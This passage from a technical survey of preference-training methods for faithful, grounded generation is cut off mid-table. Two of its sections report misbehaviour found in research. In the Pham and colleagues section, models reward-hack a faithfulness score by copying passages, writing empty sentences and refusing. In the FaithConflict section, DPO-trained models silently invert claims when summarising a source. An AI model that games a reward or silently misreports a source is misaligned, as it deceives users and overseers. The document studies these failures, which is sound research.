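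This produced 35,000 training pairs from the outputs of 12 models, which answered web questions, summarised news and described restaurants from structured data. Human annotators agreed with o3-mini on 81% of 300 sampled pairs. Existing reward models agreed with o3-mini on less than 80% of the test pairs, while a reward model trained on the new data agreed on more than 80%. Since o3-mini also labelled the test pairs, the new model's advantage may partly reflect o3-mini's particular preferences.

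Developers can also keep existing preference data and correct labels that favour false answers. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, did this with a variant of DPO called F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as factual ($h=0$) or hallucinated ($h=1$). If the chosen answer was hallucinated and the rejected one factual, a program swapped their labels. F-DPO then trains on the loss

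$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big), \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the marks of the chosen and the rejected answer after any swap, and $m$ is the chosen answer's change in log-probability minus the rejected one's, as in ordinary DPO. The number $\lambda$ sets how much further apart training should push the two answers when only the chosen one is factual. If only the chosen answer had been factual in the DPO example near the start, $\lambda = 10$ would have raised the loss from 0.474 to 0.974, so training would have pushed harder. Chaduvula and colleagues used $\lambda = 100$ in their main experiments.

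F-DPO measures factuality, not faithfulness. Chaduvula and colleagues define hallucination by accepted world knowledge, and GPT-4o-mini, which marked the answers, received only a question and an answer, with no separate source document. It would probably mark both observatory answers as factual, so F-DPO would leave a label preferring the fuller answer unchanged. The same rule could work for grounded generation if the marks came from a judge that reads the source, but they would be only as reliable as that judge.

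On the researchers' own test questions, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4% before training to 30.2% with ordinary DPO and 8.4% with F-DPO. Most of this improvement came from the $\lambda$ term, since label swapping alone gave 28.0% and the $\lambda$ term alone gave 15.0%. Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 9.8% before training to 11.6% after it, although Chaduvula and colleagues claim consistent gains across seven models. On AlpacaEval's questions, where the untrained models already made few errors, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. GPT-4o-mini graded all these answers and also supplied the training marks.

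### Rejected summaries with injected errors

A developer who inserts an error into a good summary already knows which version is worse, so doesn't need a judge to label the pair. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, January 2026) made preference pairs this way. The chosen summary was the reference summary from an existing dataset. For the rejected summary, a program found names and other specific details in the reference, and a language model replaced them with false ones. The researchers then had some sentences paraphrased and unsupported information added to them.

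The amount of unsupported information added to the rejected summaries mattered. With the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, changing details and adding a little unsupported information worked best, raising the faithfulness score from 0.73 after SFT to 0.77. Changing details alone gave 0.71, as did changing details and rewriting at least half of the summary. Lakara and colleagues suggest that if the rejected summary differs too much in style, the model learns the chosen summary's style instead of its faithfulness.

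DPO's advantage over SFT disappeared in the larger models:

| Qwen 2.5 model | Before training | SFT on references | DPO on injected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The larger models had less room to improve. They may also have made few errors as obvious as a wrong name, and if so, training against such errors in the rejected summaries would have helped them little. Using three rejected summaries for each chosen one didn't help either. With the smallest model, every version of this method scored below ordinary DPO.

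### Does faithfulness follow model size?

The first column of the table shows that, before any training, each larger Qwen 2.5 model wrote more faithful summaries than the next smaller one. If the 3-billion-parameter model's score of 0.91 and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's 0.81 carry over to the prompts that Geng and colleagues used, their strength ranking, which prefers the larger model's answer, favoured the more faithful model on average, though not necessarily the more faithful answer in each pair. Before training, the larger of FeedSum's two Llama 3 models was also the more faithful, according to all three evaluators.

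Song and colleagues don't report separate faithfulness scores for their 13 summarisers, so FeedSum can't show whether the pattern holds across model families. Newer figures suggest that it doesn't. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, October 2026) measured errors in answers based on retrieved passages, excluding sentences that the models had copied. Before any further training, 7.0% of the remaining sentences from Qwen3.5-4B were not supported by the passages, compared with 17.9% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, a model twice its size.

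### Learning to copy

Pham and colleagues left out copied sentences because a sentence taken word for word from the source is almost always supported, so copying can raise a faithfulness score without making a model's own sentences more reliable. They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that need longer answers, an automatic checker found that 15.3% of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported, compared with 4.2% of those it copied. Human labels on another dataset show a similar gap, 12.2% against 1.9%.

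The effect on a faithfulness reward $R$, the share of an answer's sentences that the checker finds supported, follows from a short calculation. Let $\rho$ be the share of copied sentences, and let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of copied and self-written sentences that have support. Then

$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Based on the ASQA figures, an answer with no copied sentences would score 84.7% on average. Copying half the sentences would raise the score to about 90% without making the sentences the model wrote itself any more reliable.

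Most of the experiments used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model writes eight answers to each question, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more probable. Pham and colleagues also trained two models with DPO on preference pairs in which the chosen answer had the higher value of $R$. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. "Empty sentences" are self-written sentences that the checker accepts even when it is given only the question, such as "The song was released" for a question about a song. The last column is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response.

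| Training | Reward | Words per answer | Copied words | Refusals | Empty sentences | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, penalty for drift | 92.3% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, penalty for copying | 92.0% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 20.2% |
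| DPO | 94.6% | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% | 41.8% |
| DPO, equal copying in each pair | 90.4% | 59.7 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 21.5% | 43.8% |

With plain GRPO, the reward was almost perfect, but the answers shrank to about 14 words, most of them copied, and left out much of what the questions asked for. Llama-3.1-8B's most frequent sentences were instead "A film was made" and "A song was released". Its answers earned a reward of 99.8% but contained 0.5% of the expected information.

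Neither of the usual defences worked well, because each blocked only one way of raising the reward. With a penalty for drifting from the original model, copying stayed at its old level, but answers became shorter and refusals more than doubled. A penalty for copying reduced copying, but the model then refused to answer nearly two thirds of the questions.

DPO did less damage than plain GRPO but still increased copying. This happened even when the two answers in each pair contained almost the same share of copied words, so the labels did not favour copying. Pham and colleagues think the preference for supported answers was enough to make the model's wording closer to that of the passages.

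In FeedSum, by contrast, DPO hardly increased copying. Its labels also depended on completeness and conciseness, which may have limited copying because leaving out key facts lowered a summary's average score. But the tasks and the models that wrote the answers differed too. A copied sentence containing a key fact would also have scored perfectly on both faithfulness and conciseness.

### Credit for a model's own sentences

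Pham and colleagues propose to give credit only for supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that say more than the question. They call this Authored-Sentence Credit. A copied or empty sentence gets no credit. For any other sentence, the credit depends on the probability $p$ that the checker gives to its being supported:

$$\phi(p) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

A sentence with a probability of 0.5 or less gets a reward of 0, one with 0.6 gets about 0.26, and one with 0.9 gets about 0.85. Training then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers. Ordinary GRPO instead gives every sentence in an answer the same weight, so a copied sentence benefits from the good ones around it.

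Across four models and five datasets, the share of self-written sentences without support fell by a median of 38%, while the number of supported ones per answer rose by 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals all became rarer. Human annotators found 24.8% of the sentences from the trained Llama-3.1-8B unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. Two model judges compared whole answers and rated those from the trained and untrained models about equally good.

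The rule against copying is rather arbitrary for a short source like the observatory notice. The plain answer, "It opens on Friday evenings in October, and the tour covers Saturn", has 12 words, including a run of five that also appears in the notice. That run is 42% of the answer, just low enough not to count as copied. An answer that quoted the notice's two sentences would get no credit, although it would serve the visitor equally well. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary faithfulness reward is enough when users want quotations.

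A more serious problem for grounded generation is that the method doesn't reward justified refusals. Qwen3.5-9B refused 4.9% of questions before training and 0.2% afterwards, averaged over the five datasets. When the passages didn't contain the answer, a model judge preferred the untrained model's refusals. Pham and colleagues suggest combining their method with separate training on when to refuse.

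## Grounded preference pairs a model makes for itself: SSFO and GenDiE

FeedSum and RAGferee both needed a model judge to check answers against their sources. *SSFO* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, August 2025) doesn't use a judge. The model in training answers a question once with the source and once without it, and the answer written with the source becomes the chosen one. Like the self-rewarding loop, SSFO uses the model's own answers, but it doesn't score them. It labels each answer only by the prompt that produced it, as in Lambert's example of the poem with and without a constraint.

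SSFO stands for Self-Supervised Faithfulness Optimization. It works like this:

1. Tang and colleagues drew questions and passages from MS MARCO, the collection of search queries that RAGferee also uses.
2. The model answered each question with the passages in its prompt, then again with the question alone. Both prompts told it to reply "I don't know" if it wasn't sure.
3. The researchers discarded pairs in which the answer without the source was "I don't know". They report keeping 966 pairs for Llama-3-8B, 643 for Qwen2.5-7B and 842 for Mistral-7B. (They also report starting from 900 questions, which doesn't fit the first figure.)
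4. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

The loss in the last step uses the probability of each answer given the source, including the one the model wrote without seeing the source. Training therefore makes the model less likely to answer from memory when it has a source.

About 400 to 500 pairs were enough for 85% of the full gain. Tang and colleagues think so few were needed because both answers have the model's own style, which leaves faithfulness as the main difference. Their sample pair casts some doubt on this. Asked how to clean a computer screen, the model began the chosen answer with "Based on the passages" and wrote a numbered list, while the rejected answer was a plain paragraph. By Curci and colleagues' formula, if 60% of chosen answers and no rejected ones opened with such a phrase, the phrase alone would identify the chosen answer in 80% of pairs.

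### Where the lost probability goes

The chosen answers in SSFO are imperfect, because the model wrote them before this training and may have added facts that aren't in the source. Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to likelihood displacement, DPO's tendency to make both the chosen and rejected answers less probable. They saw this in SSFO too, and examined which tokens gained the lost probability.

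A language model picks its next token by comparing its internal state with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding vector. Let $W_z$ be the vector of token $z$, let $s$ be the token that the model would produce using the source $D$, and let $m$ be the one it would produce from memory. Adapting an earlier theorem about DPO, Tang and colleagues give the rate at which $z$ gains probability during training as

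$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi_\theta(z \mid x, D) \;\propto\; \langle W_z,\; W_s - W_m\rangle$$

For $z = s$ this is $\lVert W_s\rVert^2 - \langle W_s, W_m\rangle$, which is large if the two vectors point in different directions. For $z = m$ it is $\langle W_m, W_s\rangle - \lVert W_m\rVert^2$, which is then negative. A token unrelated to either has a value near zero. Probability should therefore move from $m$ to $s$ without affecting the rest of the vocabulary.

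The researchers checked this on MemoTrap, a test that asks for familiar sayings with unfamiliar endings. One prompt asks for a quote that begins "If you want a thing done right, do it" and ends in the word "right", where the familiar ending is "yourself". After training, the requested endings were more probable and the familiar ones less so, with a correlation of −0.58 between the two changes. The probabilities of other tokens hardly changed.

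The theory describes only the single token where the two answers diverge, and Tang and colleagues argue that the vectors should line up in this way but don't measure whether they do. A more important limit for grounded generation is that the token $s$ is whatever the model writes when it has the source, whether or not the source supports it. If the model tends to add the sentence about Saturn's size when it reads the observatory's notice, then according to the formula, SSFO can strengthen that tendency too.

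A variant called SSFO-λ encourages the displacement by multiplying the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a number $\lambda$ above 1. In ordinary DPO, lowering the log-probabilities of both answers by 10 leaves the loss unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1.5$, the same drop raises the quantity inside $\sigma$ by $0.1 \times (-10 + 15) = 0.5$, so the loss falls. Earlier work had found that encouraging displacement could make a model write unreadable text, but Tang and colleagues found steady gains for values of $\lambda$ up to 1.5.

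### What SSFO improved

The next table gives the share of correct answers on four tests. NQ-Swap replaces the true answer in a passage with another name, so the model has to follow the passage rather than its memory. NQ-Open and SQuAD contain ordinary questions about supplied passages.

| Model | Training | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | NQ-Open | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 73.5 | 73.6 | 80.2 | 88.2 |
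| | SSFO | 81.2 | 76.3 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| | SSFO-λ | 82.8 | 78.4 | 85.7 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 79.4 | 54.2 | 82.3 | 90.3 |
| | SSFO | 84.2 | 57.7 | 83.9 | 92.0 |
| | SSFO-λ | 84.9 | 60.8 | 84.5 | 93.3 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 67.8 | 34.3 | 79.1 | 84.8 |
| | SSFO | 86.7 | 37.2 | 87.5 | 89.0 |
| | SSFO-λ | 85.5 | 46.9 | 90.3 | 88.5 |

Gains on NQ-Swap were smaller for larger models, falling from 13.9 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 2.7 points for the 72-billion-parameter one. The English training pairs also helped in other languages. Llama's score rose from 78.6% to 83.1% on Spanish questions and from 78.8% to 84.9% on Chinese ones.

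An answer counts as correct on these tests if it contains the expected word or phrase. As with DROP, the scores therefore don't measure whether the source supports the rest of the answer.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the models may also have learned to copy. When asked what people often call cultural imperialism, the Llama model gave two names from memory before SSFO. After SSFO, it repeated the opening of the passage almost word for word, saying that a country's influence "is felt in social and cultural circles", and gave no other name. Tang and colleagues mark this response as faithful, which it is, but it doesn't answer the question.

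The models largely kept their general ability to follow instructions, as measured by FollowBench, which tests how many levels of increasingly strict instructions a model can satisfy. Llama's score rose from 2.54 to 2.70 with SSFO and fell slightly to 2.50 with SSFO-λ. Qwen's score rose from 2.68 to 2.70 with SSFO and fell to 2.62 with SSFO-λ. Tang and colleagues did not test whether the models still recalled as many facts without a source. This would be worth testing, since many of the rejected answers were presumably true.

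### Two questions that test the rule

Suppose the question is who founded Google, and the passage names Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The model will give the same names with or without the passage. If the two answers match word for word, their terms in the loss cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair. If only the wording differs, DPO can only train the model to prefer one wording, and the answer labeled as rejected is fully supported by the passage. SSFO has no step that removes such pairs.

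For a question that the source can't answer, take the price of a ticket to the observatory. The result depends on when the model chooses to guess:

| Answer with the notice | Answer without the notice | Effect in SSFO |
|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | I don't know. | The pair is dropped |
| I don't know. | Entry is free. | Training rewards the refusal |
| Entry is free. | I don't know. | The pair is dropped |
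| Entry costs $10. | Entry is free. | Training rewards one guess over another |

Discarding pairs whose rejected answer is "I don't know" is useful here, because the third pair would otherwise teach the model to guess. But it also discards the question about opening days if the model replies "I don't know" without the notice. SSFO therefore trains the model mostly on questions that it answers from memory, correctly or not. SSFO can also reward a needless refusal. If the model guessed the opening days without the notice but replied "I don't know" with it, the refusal would become the chosen answer. None of the benchmarks was designed to measure refusals.

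Another problem is that the prompt calls for "I don't know" when the model is unsure, not when the source lacks the answer. If a visitor asked which planet is the largest in the Solar System, the model could confidently answer Jupiter both with and without the source. The chosen answer would then be true but unsupported by the source.

### GenDiE: one sentence at a time

In March 2025, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*, had applied a similar contrast to single sentences. Their method, GenDiE, also lets the model score its own sentences. For a question $q$, a source $D$ and the earlier sentences $A$ of an answer, the score of the next sentence $a$, with $|a|$ tokens, is

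$$S(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log P_\theta(a_t \mid q, D, A, a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1})$$

This is the average log-probability per token. Averaging avoids the direct penalty on long answers that affected the scores in the legal study by Franzone and colleagues.

Write $p(a) = e^{S(a)}$, and let $a'$ be the rejected sentence. For each pair, training maximises

$$\log p(a) + \lambda \log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(a)}{1-p(a)} - \log\frac{p(a')}{1-p(a')}\right)$$

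with $\lambda = 0.5$. The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen sentence. The second widens the gap between the odds of the two sentences. Unlike DPO, the method needs no reference model.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in three rounds, using passages and questions from ASQA. In the first round, the chosen sentences came from human-written answers, and the model wrote the rejected ones without seeing the passages. Filtering left 11,531 training items.

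In later rounds, the model wrote both sentences in each pair. It generated three candidates for the first sentence, three continuations of each, and so on, forming a tree of possible answers. The researchers selected the complete answer that best matched the expected short answers from the dataset. Each sentence in that answer was paired with an alternative from the same point in the tree and became the chosen sentence if the model had scored it higher. Human-made answers therefore still determined which path through the tree the model learned from.

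Two automatic checkers, AlignScore and a T5 model trained to recognise whether one text supports another, measured faithfulness. The table also includes ConFiQA, where the passages contain deliberate falsehoods and the expected answer is the one the passage supports.

| Training | ASQA, AlignScore | ASQA, T5 | ASQA, expected answers found | ConFiQA, T5 | ConFiQA, passage's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
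| SFT on human answers | 65.3 | 57.5 | 41.9 | 40.7 | 34.6 |
| GenDiE, round 1 | 70.2 | 63.0 | 43.1 | 65.7 | 71.7 |
| GenDiE, round 2 | 73.1 | 68.2 | 43.6 | 68.6 | 73.2 |
| GenDiE, round 3 | 73.9 | 69.2 | 43.6 | 70.2 | 73.7 |

Nearly all the gain on ConFiQA came in the first round, before the model had learned from any sentences it had scored. On ASQA the second round also helped considerably, and the third added about a point or less. The model's own sentences contributed something, because a version that used human sentences in all three rounds reached only 65.3% (last column) on ConFiQA.

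GenDiE's sentence-by-sentence approach mattered for long answers. A version that compared whole answers ended at 56.5 on ASQA by the T5 measure, slightly below plain SFT. When asked when Apple made the first iPhone, that version gave the right date but then called the phone a revolutionary device and a game-changer, which the passages did not say. GenDiE gave the release date and details of the announcement, all from the passages.

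### Does a high probability show support?

A sentence can be probable because the source supports it, because it is common knowledge, or because it is predictable. The next table shows invented scores for two sentences about the observatory.

| Sentence | Score with the notice | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| The October tour covers Saturn. | −0.9 | −3.2 |
| Saturn is the second-largest planet in the Solar System. | −0.5 | −0.6 |

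GenDiE gives the second sentence a higher score, although only the first has support. The change between the columns is more informative, because the notice moves the first sentence's negative score 72% closer to zero and the second's only 17%.

Li and colleagues use almost this comparison as a filter in the first round. They keep a rejected sentence only if the passages help predict it less than they help predict the human one. In a test of that round, the filter raised AlignScore on ASQA from 68.6 to 70.5. In later rounds they rely on the plain score, so they could choose the sentence about Saturn's size and train the model to write it more often.

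The model's own score worked fairly well. When the researchers used the T5 checker instead to choose the sentences for the second round, the resulting model reached 73.8 on AlignScore, compared with 73.1 for the model's own choices, but gave slightly fewer of the expected answers. They didn't test random selection, so it isn't clear how much either scorer contributed beyond the rest of the training.

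Results from different ways of generating text also suggest that more probable text tends to be better supported by the source. GenDiE normally wrote the most probable token at each step. With beam search, which compares several continuations to find a more probable sequence, the same trained model's AlignScore on ASQA rose from 73.9 to 82.3. It reached 84.9 when the search also chose between whole sentences by their scores. But once a model starts copying a passage, the rest of the passage is also highly probable, and Pham and colleagues found that copying by itself raises faithfulness scores. Li and colleagues did not measure how much their model copied.

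### SCOPE: answers spoiled on purpose

In SSFO, the answer from memory may happen to be right. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, instead made rejected answers that were very likely to contain errors. They first fine-tuned a model on half of a dataset. For each item in the other half, the human-written reference became the chosen answer, and two models together wrote the rejected one. At each step, the next token came from

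$$\begin{cases} p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid D, y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha \\ p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } \alpha \end{cases}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. The base model is the original one before fine-tuning, and it never sees the source. It continues the text fluently but has to make up the content.

One source was a table showing that Daniel Henry Chamberlain became governor of South Carolina in 1874. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the spoiled description added that he was the first governor elected by popular vote. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it gave 1974 as the start of his term. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it was about a discovery by a Japanese amateur astronomer.

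Even this method doesn't guarantee an unfaithful answer. In a 20-token sentence with $\alpha = 0.1$, there is a 12% chance that every token comes from the model that can see the source. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the chance is about one in a million, although some tokens from the base model will be harmless words such as "the". The best values of $\alpha$ were between 0.4 and 0.6. Below that range, DPO could hardly separate the two answers, lowered the probability of both, and left the model repeating itself. Above it, the answers were so easy to tell apart that the model learned little.

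Llama-2-7B's AlignScore on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, was 56.3 after SFT on the full dataset and 65.1 with SCOPE. On medical papers, SCOPE raised the score from 46.9 to 58.2. When people compared descriptions of 125 tables, they found SCOPE's more faithful in 40% of cases and the SFT model's in 15%. But on restaurant descriptions, one of the faithfulness measures fell from 93.4 to 91.6 for Llama-2-13B.

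On XSum, overlap with the human summaries fell from 34.9 to 27.6. Duong and colleagues suggest that the model was moving away from irrelevant content it had learned during SFT. That is plausible, since human summaries can contain unsupported facts, as some of FeedSum's did. Such facts can also weaken SCOPE's labels, because people wrote the chosen answers. Copying may also have lowered the overlap, since the researchers noticed that SCOPE's summaries tended to quote the articles directly.

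Duong and colleagues also applied SCOPE to a model trained on Alpaca's general instructions, to check whether the method reduced general skill. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 41.1% to 39.8%. The TruthfulQA score rose from 30.7 to 32.0, and the average over five tests was almost unchanged. Faithfulness improved by only about two points in this setting.

### REFO: repeated rounds with an outside detector

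*REFO* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAAI conference by a group that included several of SSFO's researchers, repeats the contrast over five rounds and adds a check. Each round starts with answers written with and without the source. The current model and its predecessor then both answer with the source, and the current model's answer becomes the chosen one. A separate program, HHEM-2.1-Open, scores how well the source supports each answer, and a pair stays in the data only if the chosen answer scores higher by a set margin.

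SCOPE gets its chosen answers from people and needs no checker, while REFO relies on the detector instead of human answers. The detector should remove the pair about Google's founders, because both answers would have nearly the same score. It could still keep a pair with scores of 0.45 and 0.15, even though the source gives neither answer much support. Refusals are harder to handle, because "I don't know" makes no claim that the source could support.

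The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B. Wang and colleagues retrained SCOPE on the same dataset they used for REFO.

| Training | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | SQuAD | ConFiQA, several false facts | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 73.6 | 88.2 | 33.7 | 2.75 |
| SCOPE | 76.7 | 10.0 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 0.16 |
| REFO | 90.1 | 80.2 | 93.3 | 74.0 | 2.81 |

REFO's score on NQ-Swap is also well above the 81.2 that SSFO reached from the same starting point, but REFO had several times as much data, with 1,000 new questions in each round.

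SCOPE's collapse on FollowBench conflicts with the nearly unchanged average that Duong and colleagues found. The difference probably comes from the fine-tuning done before the preference pairs are used. SCOPE was designed for models that do a single task, and fine-tuning on short answers to search queries may have left the model unable to do much else. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the two kinds of label differ.

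REFO didn't always get the best score either. On ConFiQA's questions with several false facts, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score only from 40.2 to 43.2, while a method that changes how tokens are chosen from the untrained model reached 58.7. Removing the comparison between successive models lowered the final results for Llama and Mistral. The detector helped Llama and Qwen, but seems to have left Mistral with too few pairs.

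### Two earlier sources of labels

Two methods from 2024, now mainly of historical interest, took their labels from existing data about facts and support. In August, Naseem, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Grounded Preference Model for LLM Alignment*, trained a reward model on synthetic preference pairs and entailment data, which consists of pairs of texts marked by whether the first supports the second. They then used reinforcement learning to train Mistral-7B-Instruct to score highly on the reward model. GPT-4 judged Mistral's answers to be much better grounded after this training.

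An entailment label is a direct judgment of whether the source supports an answer, whereas SSFO infers this from the prompt and GenDiE infers it from probability. But the label doesn't show whether the answer is useful. For example, the notice entails "The October tour covers Saturn", but that doesn't help a visitor who asked about the opening days.

In *Context-DPO* (December 2024), Bi, Huang and colleagues wrote passages with false facts so that the answer based on the passage would always differ from the answer from memory. In one passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is an American and Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The question is who is head of state of Moore's country of citizenship. The chosen answer is "Željko Komšić" and the rejected one is "Charles III". A program wrote the reasoning in both answers from the same templates, which leaves little difference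 in style for DPO to learn.

These passages make up the ConFiQA benchmark. On its simplest questions, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 35.8% to 69.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2-7B. SFT on the same chosen answers raised each model's share by about one point, so the larger gains depended on the contrast with the rejected answers. Before training, newer models often followed the false passages less than older ones did. Llama-2-7B followed them on 61.5% of questions and GPT-4o on 12.1%.

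The construction guarantees that the chosen answer follows the passage and the rejected one contradicts it, whereas self-made pairs have no such guarantee. It doesn't cover answers that add true facts from outside the passage, because both responses keep to the question. It also doesn't cover questions the passage can't answer, because every passage contains an answer. A model trained on these pairs could still add Saturn's size to an otherwise faithful answer or invent a ticket price that the passage doesn't give.

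Every Context-DPO pair also rewards a false statement over a true one, which teaches the model to repeat a passage's mistakes. Bi and colleagues report that this did no harm on TruthfulQA, but that test supplies no passages, so it doesn't measure how the trained model handles a passage with an unintentional error.

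## Whether stronger, preference-trained models report sources faithfully: FaithConflict

Context-DPO trained models to repeat false passages. A model that hasn't had such training may correct a false claim without telling the reader, even when asked only to summarise the text. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and how the rate changes with preference training and model size.

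Their dataset, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair are identical except for one claim. In one pair, the claim is either that the Earth orbits the Sun or that the Sun orbits the Earth. In another, it is either that mRNA vaccines do not alter human DNA or that COVID-19 vaccines alter it permanently. A document is "confirming" if its claim agrees with what models are likely to have learned, and "opposing" if it conflicts with that. The measure is the difference between the two rates of faithful summaries:

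$$\text{FaithGap} = P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{confirming}) - P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{opposing})$$

The documents average 264 words and present the claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions, so nothing in the writing suggests that the claim might be wrong. Of the pairs, 386 concern safety (misinformation and stereotypes), 248 concern facts and mathematics unrelated to safety, and 306 concern contested questions such as the effect of immigration on wages.

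The researchers tested 22 checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Most were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each checkpoint summarised every document in one sentence, and Qwen 2.5 32B classified the summaries. Five people also classified 100 of the summaries, and their majority verdict on whether a summary was faithful matched Qwen's every time.

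### What counts as faithful

Suppose the observatory's notice contained the false statement that Saturn is the largest planet in the Solar System. FaithConflict's eight classes would apply like this:

| Invented summary | Class | Counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn is the largest planet. | Faithful | Yes |
| Saturn is the largest planet. (Note: Jupiter is larger.) | Transparent disclaimer | Yes |
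| The notice claims that Saturn is the largest planet. | Hedging | No |
| The notice falsely states that Saturn is the largest planet. | Editorial labelling | No |
| Saturn is the largest planet. However, Jupiter is actually larger. | Appended correction | No |
| The notice describes an imaginary Solar System. | Interpretive reframing | No |
| I can't summarise this notice. | Refusal | No |
| Saturn is the second-largest planet. | Silent inversion | No |

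Some of these choices are debatable. The note about Jupiter isn't in the source, but it passes because it is clearly separate from the summary. Refusals count as unfaithful, whereas *MAM-AI* treats them as unhelpful but not unfaithful. The instructions to the judge list "according to the document" as a hedging phrase, although many readers would consider it accurate reporting.

The judge checks only the central claim. A summary of the original notice that added Saturn's true size would probably pass, because none of the classes covers extra facts. FaithConflict therefore measures whether a model changes the source's claims, but provides little evidence about whether it adds to them.

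### The gap before and after DPO

*Dancing in Chains* (2024) had already reported that fine-tuning LLaMA-7B to follow instructions made its answers less faithful to a supplied text. Zahraei and colleagues could study preference training separately because the developers of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 published checkpoints from each training stage. The next table gives the gaps in percentage points. The final models in it have also gone through reinforcement learning.

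| Model | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO | Gap in final model | Faithful on opposing documents, after SFT | The same, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 | 89.6% | 70.1% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 92.9% | 65.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 | 86.6% | 71.9% |

At every stage, at least 95% of the models' summaries of confirming documents were faithful, so the models had not become worse at summarising in general. Most of the change came from safety documents. On opposing safety documents, Tülu 3 70B's rate of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, and its rate of silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Hedging rose by less than three percentage points, so readers would usually have had no sign that the summary differed from the source. On contested questions, the gap stayed close to zero.

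Tülu 3's preference labels came from GPT-4o's ratings, while Olmo 3 mixed GPT-judged pairs with strength-ranked ones. DPO widened the gap by 19.8 points in Tülu 3 8B, 6.3 in Olmo 3 7B and 12.4 in Olmo 3 32B. The recipes also differ in their starting models, their prompts and the models that wrote the answers, so these results don't show that strength-ranked labels do less harm. To isolate the effect of the labels, a researcher would have to train the same model on the same answers with each kind of label.

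The effect of DPO also depended on the task. When the models answered a question about the document instead of summarising it, Tülu 3 8B already had a gap of 26.3 points after SFT, and DPO reduced it slightly to 23.2. For Tülu 3 70B, the gap on the same task rose from 13.0 to 35.1.

For Olmo 3 7B, the researchers also examined how each stage of training changed the probabilities of a fixed set of summaries. The final model wrote 128 summaries of each document, which the researchers sorted into faithful and unfaithful ones. They then scored every summary at each stage $t$ with

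$$s_t(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\left[\log P_t(y \mid x) - \log P_t(y)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt containing the document, $y$ is a summary of $|y|$ tokens, and $P_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the summary at that stage. The score shows how much the prompt raises the summary's average log-probability per token, much like the earlier comparison of sentences with and without the observatory's notice.

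At every training stage, faithful summaries scored higher than unfaithful ones in more than half of the comparisons. On safety documents, this share fell sharply at DPO and recovered only partly afterwards. On other documents, it hardly fell and ended higher than in the pretrained model. DPO therefore seems to have weakened Olmo 3's preference for faithful summaries mainly on safety topics.

### Why DPO might widen the gap

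Zahraei and colleagues suggest that, in preference pairs, labellers reject faithful summaries of harmful claims because they prefer helpful and harmless answers. Training on these pairs would teach the model not to repeat claims it has learned to treat as false or harmful, even when its task is to report them. The researchers tested this explanation in three ways.

First, they used Tülu 3's reward model to measure indirectly what the preference data rewards. For each document, they used fixed templates to write a faithful and an unfaithful response of about the same length and style, then checked which one the model scored higher.

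| Subject of the claim | Faithful response scored higher |
|---|---|
| Contested questions | 97.4% |
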